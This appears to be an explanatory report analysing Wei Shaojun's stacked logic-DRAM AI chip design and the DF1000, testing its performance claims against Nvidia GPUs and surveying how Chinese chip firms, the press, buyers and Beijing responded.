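| A100 | 312 | 3.2 million | 1,280 MW |
| H100 | 989 | 1.0 million | 710 MW |
| B200 | 2,250 | 0.44 million | 440 MW |

According to TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM*, the Chinese outlet PCPOP reported that Wei said his figures surpass the A100's. His efficiency figure is about 2.6 times the A100's at 16 bits, but his speed figure, 120 TFLOPS, is less than 40% of the A100's and an eighth of the H100's.

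The gap matters because a centre of small chips has to divide each job into more pieces and send more results between chips. The network that carries those results also uses electricity. Nvidia's server with eight B200s draws up to 14.3 kW, nearly 80% more than the GPUs alone use at 1,000 W each. With the same percentage overhead, Wei's centre would need almost 900 MW, and a network linking 8.3 million chips would probably increase that.

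The promised 85% saving is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's ratings. At 16 bits, Wei's chips would use 61% less power than A100s and 29% less than H100s for the same peak speed, but 12% more than B200s. His implied baseline of 0.3 TFLOPS per watt is below the A100's rating even in TF32. He may have used ordinary processors as the baseline, since Tom's Hardware reports that he also compared his chip's efficiency with Intel's Xeon. Or he may have compared his chip's peak performance with a GPU's actual performance. An A100 that spends most of its time waiting for memory and reaches 38% of its peak would deliver 0.3 TFLOPS per watt. Either comparison could be useful, but neither supports an 85% saving over an Nvidia 4 nm GPU that is kept busy.

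The 57% cost figure is even harder to test without prices. At peak, one H100 does the work of about eight of Wei's chips. For the figure to hold against a data centre of H100s, each of his chips, including its share of the building and network, would have to cost no more than about 7% as much as an H100 with its own share. That might be feasible for a small chip made on an old process, but he would have to publish his costs to show it.

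### Why the design suits writing better than training

Peak TFLOPS matter only when the memory can keep up. The useful measure is operations per byte: how many calculations a program does for each byte it reads. Any task takes at least as long as the larger of these two times:

- calculations ÷ the chip's peak speed
- bytes read ÷ the memory bandwidth

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a conventional model uses every weight for each token. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition, which works out to one operation per byte. An H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so when it generates text for a single user, its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. Serving many users together reduces this idle time, because the chip reads each weight once and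 uses it for all of them.

The DF1000's claimed bandwidth of 6.4 TB/s works out at 81 operations per byte, so it could keep its circuits busy with far fewer simultaneous users. For example, a model with 10 billion weights occupies 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Serving one user, an H100 with 3.35 TB/s could generate at most 168 tokens per second. The DF1000 has only about half the H100's arithmetic speed, but it could generate at most 320 if the model fits in its memory. A B200, with 8 TB/s, could generate at most 400.

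In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens together and reuses each weight for all of them. It performs thousands of operations per byte, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and the DF1000 goes from leading the H100 to trailing it by nearly half. The same applies when a model reads a long prompt before answering, a stage called prefill. Li and colleagues therefore recommend GPUs or TPUs for prefill and stacked DRAM for writing the answer. They add that existing stacked-DRAM designs work as part of the memory system of a GPU or similar processor. Such a design would make a GPU better at one job, whereas Wei wants to replace GPUs, including for training.

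### What engineers have built

Chinese engineers had bonded logic to DRAM well before Wei's speech. In 2022, Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, and the Xi'an memory company UniIC reported a working chip with 55 nm logic and 25 nm DRAM. Niu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *184QPS/W 64Mb/mm2 3D Logic-to-DRAM Hybrid Bonding*, gave its bandwidth as 1.38 TB/s and its memory energy as 0.88 picojoules per bit. They tested it on finding and ranking suitable items in a shopping-style recommendation system. It processed 401 queries per second, almost ten times as many as an Intel Xeon server processor but below the design's theoretical maximum of 512.

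This is good evidence for Wei's claims about memory but weak evidence for his claims about computing. The chip's neural-network engine did 0.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second, one two-hundredth of the speed Wei promised, but it took up only 1% of the chip's 602 mm², and the team didn't need a bigger one. The chip's memory capacity is a more basic limitation. It held 4.5 gigabytes, compared with 80 for an H100, so the 20-gigabyte model above would need five of these chips. More layers of DRAM would help, and Li and colleagues describe a later test chip that stacks two layers on 28 nm logic.

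Li and colleagues built a simulator for such chips and checked it against a real one from an industrial partner. The simulated speeds were within 8.57% of the measured ones. The team then used the simulator to search for better designs, and in simulation the best one ran language models up to 3.64 times as fast as GPUs. That supports Wei's general approach, but 3.64 is the maximum gain, and the team includes engineers from UniIC, which sells stacked memory.

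Stacking creates a heat problem that a flat layout mostly avoids. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away faster when the chip is hot. The memory must then refresh more often, which takes time and power. In Wei's design, the memory lies against the part that produces most of the heat. The heat looks manageable at 60 W, but the DF1000 will use 260 W if it achieves the 2 TFLOPS per watt he promised. TrendForce's report gives no power figure for the chip.

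The other difficulty is yield, the share of chips that work. Niu and colleagues bonded whole wafers, the discs on which factories make chips, before cutting them up, so a good logic chip can end up attached to faulty memory. If 90% of the chips on every wafer work and the bonding never fails, 81% of two-layer stacks will work, but only 59% of stacks with one layer of logic and four of DRAM. Spare circuits can make some of the faulty stacks usable. According to TrendForce, Wei has conceded that stacking often lowers yields and that limited access to advanced nodes still ultimately limits performance.

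### The DF1000

Wei's company launched the DF1000 in Shanghai on 13 July 2026. SMM's *The world's first software-defined near-memory computing 3D chip was released in Shanghai* (2026) describes the same combination he had outlined in November, including the 14 nm process. The new chip's 520 TFLOPS is more than four times the November figure, so he may have been describing a smaller version or one section of this chip. The company said in July that the chip was ready for mass production and would begin shipping by the end of 2026.

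The design is no longer hypothetical, as Tom's Hardware called it in 2025, and the DF1000's specifications make Wei's original claim easier to check. The chip's memory bandwidth is nearly twice the H100's, but its computing speed is only 53% of the H100's and 23% of the B200's. The company plans to double that speed with a DF2000 in the last quarter of 2026, and again with a DF3000 in late 2027. It intends the DF3000 to compete with Nvidia's B300, but doubling 520 TFLOPS twice gives 2,080, slightly less than the B200 already offers. Unless the company moves to a better manufacturing process, those gains will have to come mostly from more silicon or a better layout.

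Other companies are also working on stacked memory. The VLSI Symposium's *VLSI2026 Technical Tipsheet* (2026) lists a paper by Japan's SAIMEMORY, Intel and Taiwan's PSMC on high-bandwidth DRAM made by bonding several wafers. China may have been early with stacked memory, but it is unlikely to be the only producer.

### Why China wants to avoid HBM

Wei's design looks stronger when compared with other chips China can make than with Nvidia's. A 2026 analysis of Huawei by Epoch AI, a research group, showed that Chinese companies are short of HBM. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips that year, with enough Chinese-made HBM for only about 240,000 of them.

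Huawei is getting around the HBM shortage by fitting half of the 1.5 million with a slower type of memory. That version, the Ascend 950PR, has a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, against 4 TB/s for the version with HBM, and Huawei intends it for prefill, where bandwidth matters less. China can make much more ordinary DRAM than HBM. If the DF1000 really gets 6.4 TB/s from ordinary DRAM, it offers four times the bandwidth of the 950PR without using HBM, and offers it for writing text, the job for which Huawei is saving its HBM.

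The shortage may not last, though. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from domestic suppliers, but expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. By then Huawei's slower chips will hold it back more. Wei's approach relieves the shortage of memory bandwidth but does much less to address slow logic.

### How home-grown the supply chain is

Wei said his scheme would rely on a "fully home-grown supply chain", and TrendForce cites a Chinese report that the DF1000's supply chain is entirely domestic. His choice of processes makes this plausible for the chips themselves. China's largest foundry, SMIC, has well-established 14 nm production, and Epoch AI reports that it also mass-produces chips on a 7 nm process. Wei's design therefore doesn't need China's best manufacturing, which Huawei is already competing for. Tom's Hardware pointed out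 that bonding logic to memory in large volumes would be newer.

Wei's two processes are exactly at the thresholds of the American controls on chipmaking equipment. A factory that already has its machines can keep making chips with them, but it may struggle to buy more, or to replace foreign ones that wear out. Slightly older processes would fall outside these thresholds, but their logic would be slower and each chip would have less memory. Wei's claim to independence depends on how many of the machines in these factories are Chinese, and neither his November figures nor the DF1000's specifications include that number.

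## How the press, Chinese chip firms and buyers responded

Bloomberg reported Wei's Singapore speech in September 2025, and Tom's Hardware retold the story under a headline in which he called on China to "stop using Nvidia GPUs for AI". Taiwan's DIGITIMES used the milder verb "cut", which leaves room for further purchases, in its headline *Beijing Tsinghua professor warns China must cut AI reliance on Nvidia*.

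Tom's Hardware mostly reported a design argument under that headline, that Asia should develop its own algorithms and a new class of processor. But the headline was about purchases, and at least one reader took it that way, asking in the comments whether this was a case of "please stop buying Nvidia gpus so we can buy them".

When Tom's Hardware covered Wei's next big speech in November, it described him as having told China to give up foreign accelerators such as the H20 and use domestic ones. In the site's September article, he mentioned the H20 only as a sign of Beijing's determination, and he wanted something other than a GPU. The November summary left out his objection to the GPU design, so a reader would assume that a Chinese GPU would satisfy him.

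### From a proposal to a "new chip"

Coverage of the November speech contained a different error. Wei had described what a 14 nm design could do, without confirming that a working chip existed. DIGITIMES presented the design as a finished product in its headline, *China's new 3D hybrid-bonded AI chip rivals Nvidia's 4nm class*, more than seven months before his company launched one. Tom's Hardware referred to "a new domestically designed AI processor" in one article, but in another it found no evidence that such a chip existed and called the speech "strictly hypothetical".

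The second article still put Nvidia's Blackwell generation in its headline. In the English text from Geopolitechs, Wei compares his design with Nvidia's "4 nm GPUs" and names only one Nvidia chip, the older H100. Both generations use 4 nm-class manufacturing, but a Blackwell B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so the headline made his claim much bolder.

The South China Morning Post was more careful, according to TrendForce (2025), reporting that the design "could approach" the capabilities of Nvidia's 4 nm processors, a weaker claim than the "comparable" performance in the translation. TrendForce and Tom's Hardware both began their headlines with "China claims", although the claim came from a professor with no government post.

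Chinese coverage also exaggerated once the chip existed. In July 2026, Eastmoney's *东方算芯展出DF1000* had "14 nm process, 4 nm performance" in its headline, though the DF1000's claimed computing speed is about half that of the H100.

### What the chip companies said and did

There is no known public reply to Wei, in Chinese or English, from Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren, Iluvatar, Cambricon, Hygon, Enflame or Huawei. Their silence is hard to interpret, because a chip company has little to gain from arguing with the vice chairman of its own trade association, and since July 2026 Wei has also been an open competitor. The firms' statements to investors and customers are evidence of their plans, but not of their opinion of him.

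Moore Threads, a Beijing company that designs GPUs, came closest to addressing the same question. Its founder, Zhang Jianzhong, told investors on 21 November 2025 that GPUs were still the dominant AI chips, though ASICs and FPGAs had won part of the market, according to GMT8 Press' *Moore's Law* (2025). Zhang spoke four days before Wei urged China to abandon the American route, so he wasn't responding to that call. He was also promoting a share offering, and the head of any GPU company would say much the same when doing so. He may have known of Wei's September speech, but the report of his remarks doesn't mention Wei.

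Moore Threads listed in Shanghai on 5 December, ten days after Wei's speech. Two weeks later it unveiled a new GPU architecture, Huagang, and two chips based on it, Huashan for AI and Lushan for graphics. The company was therefore still developing AI and graphics chips together, the shared ancestry that Wei had criticised in Singapore. TechNode reported the company's claims that Huagang provides 50% more computing for its size, is ten times as energy-efficient, and can link up to 100,000 GPUs. In Caixin's *Chinese GPU-Maker Moore Threads Unveils AI Chip to Rival Nvidia* (2025), the company describes Huashan's performance as comparable to that of Nvidia's advanced processors.

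Moore Threads seems to share Wei's view that software keeps customers tied to Nvidia, and it is building its own programming platform, MUSA. Xu's *Moore Threads unveils next-generation GPU architecture in first post-IPO appearance* describes MUSA as a Chinese alternative covering both software and hardware. In *Moore Threads takes on CUDA with MUSA*, Liang saw the December launch as a shift from headline benchmarks to winning developers. The company says MUSA supports more than 800,000 developers, about a sixth of the number Nvidia gives for CUDA. Unlike Wei, who wants to escape the Nvidia ecosystem by changing the chip, Moore Threads is trying to build a Chinese ecosystem around the same kind of chip.

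Iluvatar, Wei's Chinese example of a GPGPU maker, was even more explicit about following Nvidia. In January 2026 it announced that its designs would surpass Blackwell that year and Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, by 2027. Caixin's *Chinese GPU-Maker Challenges Nvidia in Three-Year Development Plan* (2026) adds that Iluvatar claimed about 20% better efficiency than Hopper, the H100's generation, when running DeepSeek's V3 model. These targets and the company's own test are weak evidence of whether Iluvatar can catch up. But Iluvatar is measuring itself against Nvidia's product calendar, which is what Wei means by catching up within a framework that others have set.

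Neither company can have designed these products in response to Wei, because a new chip architecture takes years to develop and Huagang appeared just over three months after his Singapore speech. A better test of his influence would be whether firms change the designs they start now, but those chips won't reach the market for some time.

### Designs, CUDA and sales

Chinese AI chips fall broadly into two groups. Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren, Iluvatar and Hygon make GPUs or GPGPUs, while Huawei, Cambricon and Enflame make domain-specific accelerators. The design usually determines how a company deals with CUDA.

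CUDA compatibility normally means that programmers can convert or recompile CUDA code without rewriting most of it. GPU makers can offer this more easily because their chips organise work in a similar way to Nvidia's. Moore Threads supplies conversion tools, MetaX advertises easy migration, and Hygon's software resembles AMD's, which resembles CUDA. Biren relies more on its own programming platform. Huawei, Cambricon and Enflame also have their own platforms, and their customers must either learn them or work in a framework such as PyTorch and leave the rest to the supplier.

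The labels in news reports can mislead. Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* counts Enflame among the "four little dragons" of Chinese GPUs, although Enflame's chip is not a GPGPU. The same article gives recent results for companies in both groups:

| Company | Design | Latest reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | GPU | 1.74 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 147% |
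| MetaX | GPGPU | 562 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, up 75% |
| Biren | GPGPU | 2025 revenue up 207% |
| Cambricon | Domain-specific | 6.00 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 108% |
| Enflame | Domain-specific | First-half 2026 revenue up 259 to 289% (company forecast) |

Moore Threads' sales grew by a larger percentage than Cambricon's, but Cambricon's sales were more than three times as large and rose by about 3.1 billion yuan, compared with 1.0 billion for Moore Threads. Cambricon also made a net profit of 2.3 billion yuan, while Moore Threads was still making a small loss. These figures show no sign that customers are abandoning Chinese GPUs.

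Huawei is much larger than any of these firms. *Why China Won't Get Its Nvidia* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) cites estimates by the research firm Bernstein that Huawei had about 40% of China's AI chip market in 2025 and could reach 50% in 2026, with Cambricon rising from 4% to 9%. If the forecast is right, these two makers of domain-specific accelerators will together have about 59% of the market in 2026.

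Huawei and Cambricon sell domain-specific accelerators, which appear to move away from Nvidia's kind of design but aren't what Wei recommends. In a July 2026 interview with 姬, he rejected such chips because they aren't flexible enough to keep up with AI algorithms, which change noticeably every two or three months. He presented his software-defined chip as a "third route". Both companies were selling these accelerators years before his speeches, so the speeches can't have caused their growth.

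Huawei's and Cambricon's sales also cast some doubt on Wei's objection. Huawei's are weaker evidence because its main customers are telecom operators and state-owned enterprises, which have political reasons to buy Chinese chips. But Caixin reports that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, uses Cambricon's chips both to train and to run models. A company that competes on the quality of its models would be unlikely to do this if the chips couldn't handle new algorithms.

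The industry's debate about architecture is mostly between two options that Wei rejects. Cao (2026), in *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip*, describes it as a choice between the versatile GPU and the specialised ASIC, with China's technology giants pursuing ASICs. Cao seems to use "ASIC" in its loose journalistic sense.

Stacking, one part of Wei's design, does have wider support. In May 2026 Huawei proposed its "Tau Scaling Law", a plan to get the benefits of denser circuits from three-dimensional design, and Cao reports that stacking has since become more popular in China. But Huawei can stack its chips without making them reconfigurable. Wei told 姬 that the software-defined architecture was the main source of his chip's performance and that placing memory nearby mainly solved the bandwidth problem.

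### Tsingmicro and the money behind reconfigurable chips

Tsingmicro, also written Tsing Micro, is the best commercial test so far of Wei's preferred architecture in China. Two Tsinghua professors, Wang Bo and Yin Shouyi, founded the spin-off in 2018, according to Caixin's *Tsing Micro Raises Over 2 Billion Yuan in State-Backed Round* (2025). Wei's known connection to the company is academic. Tsinghua University's *Wei Shaojun and Liu Leibo Research Team Proposed New Approach* describes his group's research on making reconfigurable chips easier to program, but doesn't establish that he owns any of Tsingmicro. His own company now sells a rival product.

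Caixin put Tsingmicro's shipments at more than 20 million chips, and KrASIA's *Tsing Micro nears becoming China's first listed reconfigurable chip company* later gave a figure of over 30 million. Most of these are small chips for devices. Ezviz, a maker of home cameras, took more than 5 million of them for face and voice recognition. When the total stood at 20 million, Tsingmicro had delivered nearly 20,000 accelerator cards for data centres. Huawei is expected to make about 75 times that number of AI chips in 2026 alone.

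KrASIA reports, though, that more than a dozen Chinese computing centres have each installed at least 1,000 of the cards. It also reports that Tsingmicro was one of ten Chinese chip companies to support DeepSeek's V4 model on the day of its release, using FlagOS, a shared software layer for different kinds of AI chip. This is encouraging for Wei, since software is the most obvious weakness of a new architecture, but release-day support doesn't show how fast the model ran or how much work the engineers had to do beforehand. Tsingmicro's next data-centre chip, the TX82, would be a more demanding test, because the company intends it to compete with Nvidia's H100.

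State-linked investors have put money into reconfigurable chips. The state-owned Beijing Jingneng Power Group, which operates Beijing's public AI computing centre, led the 2 billion yuan funding round that Caixin reported in December 2025. The National AI Industry Investment Fund owns shares in Wei's own company, Dongfang Suanxin, and TrendForce reports that funds affiliated with Meituan, Xiaomi and Didi have also invested in it.

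These investments come closest to an official endorsement of his architecture, but they aren't a decision against the GPU. News of the Tsingmicro round came eight days after Wei's November speech, too soon for the speech to have prompted the round. According to Tech Buzz China, Moore Threads completed the review for its listing in only 88 days, so regulators are unlikely to have been discouraging GPU companies. By January 2026 Moore Threads had a market value of about 300 billion yuan, roughly 25 times the valuation private investors gave Dongfang Suanxin that spring.

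### Beijing's instructions to buyers

Six days after Wei spoke in Singapore, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had intervened against an Nvidia chip. Later accounts differ on what the regulator ordered. Gordon (2025) wrote in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* that it had asked leading firms to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. Reuters' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia caught in 'larger agendas' of US-China clash* (2025) described an order to halt purchases and cancel existing orders, and Semafor's *China bans Nvidia's AI chips* (2025) called it a ban. Chinascope, summarising a Singapore newspaper, noted that China's foreign ministry did not confirm that the government had told companies to stop buying.

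Despite the timing, other explanations for the reported order are more likely than Wei's advice. Beijing had already discouraged companies from using the H20, and Wei cited that policy in his speech, so on this point he was following the government. Officials had also questioned Nvidia about possible location tracking in its chips, and a few days before the reported order they found that the company had broken antitrust law. Semafor quoted the China analyst Bill Bishop, who suggested that Beijing might be trying to push Washington into approving more powerful chips or to speed up the break with American technology. The first motive would mean that Beijing wanted better Nvidia chips, which is nearly the opposite of a boycott.

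The regulator objected to a particular product from one American company. None of these measures concerned chip architecture, and there is no sign that the regulator told anyone to avoid GPUs.

Beijing's later decisions also suggest that officials were not taking their policy from Wei. In January he had publicly welcomed limited H200 imports. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report that by November 2026 Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. If officials had been following Wei, they would probably have let in at least some of those chips.

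### Nvidia's share and its continued use

Estimates of Nvidia's market share in China vary widely. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that it had fallen from 95% to zero. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research, told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia had 55% of the Chinese AI chip market that year. Bernstein forecast a share of about 8% for 2026, but the research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia still accounted for 34% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of that year.

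The figures differ partly because Huang was describing Nvidia's ability to sell directly to Chinese data centres, whereas IDC was counting chips. A chip can reach a Chinese user through another seller without Nvidia recording it as a sale to China. All of these measures show a decline, but "zero" understates how much Nvidia hardware China uses.

In November 2026, Reuters published *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026), a review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts, investment plans and company disclosures. Reporters found projects and equipment agreements worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) that involved restricted Nvidia processors, mainly the H100, H200 and H800. The buyers included universities and ventures backed by local governments, which one might expect to be the most responsive to Beijing's wishes.

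The total overstates what these buyers spent on Nvidia chips, because it also includes buildings, power systems and unbuilt projects. One centre in Gansu province was due to install thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but Reuters could not tell whether they had arrived. Still, the documents are good evidence of what buyers wanted more than a year after Wei's Singapore speech.

Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips by renting computing power abroad. Wang estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. In November 2026 Washington barred such centres from providing large amounts of it to Chinese clients without a licence. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the curbs would set "everyone back in China", and the company warned that its next generation of models could take longer to develop. Switching to domestic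 chips will be slow because SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers must wait more than a year for the newest ones.

Spending is moving towards Chinese suppliers. *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 executives, who planned to spend 46% of their accelerator budgets on domestic products over the following year, up from 30%. They still expected to spend more than half on foreign chips. The survey covered software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, so it may not describe the internet giants.

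Restrictions by both governments are enough to explain most of this shift, even if buyers have not changed their opinion of chip design. Some buyers are moving to a different GPU. Bernstein expected the share of AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs, to rise from about 2% of the Chinese market in 2025 to 12% in 2026. Tech Buzz China attributes AMD's foothold to existing data centres, whose owners want to change as little of their software as possible. A customer who replaces Nvidia with AMD reduces China's dependence on one company but still uses GPUs from an American supplier.

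Beijing's largest purchasing plan also has a target based on suppliers' nationality. Gao describes a programme to spend roughly 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, with Chinese companies supplying at least 80% of core technologies such as chips. Moore Threads' GPUs would count towards that target, but SambaNova's reconfigurable chips would not.
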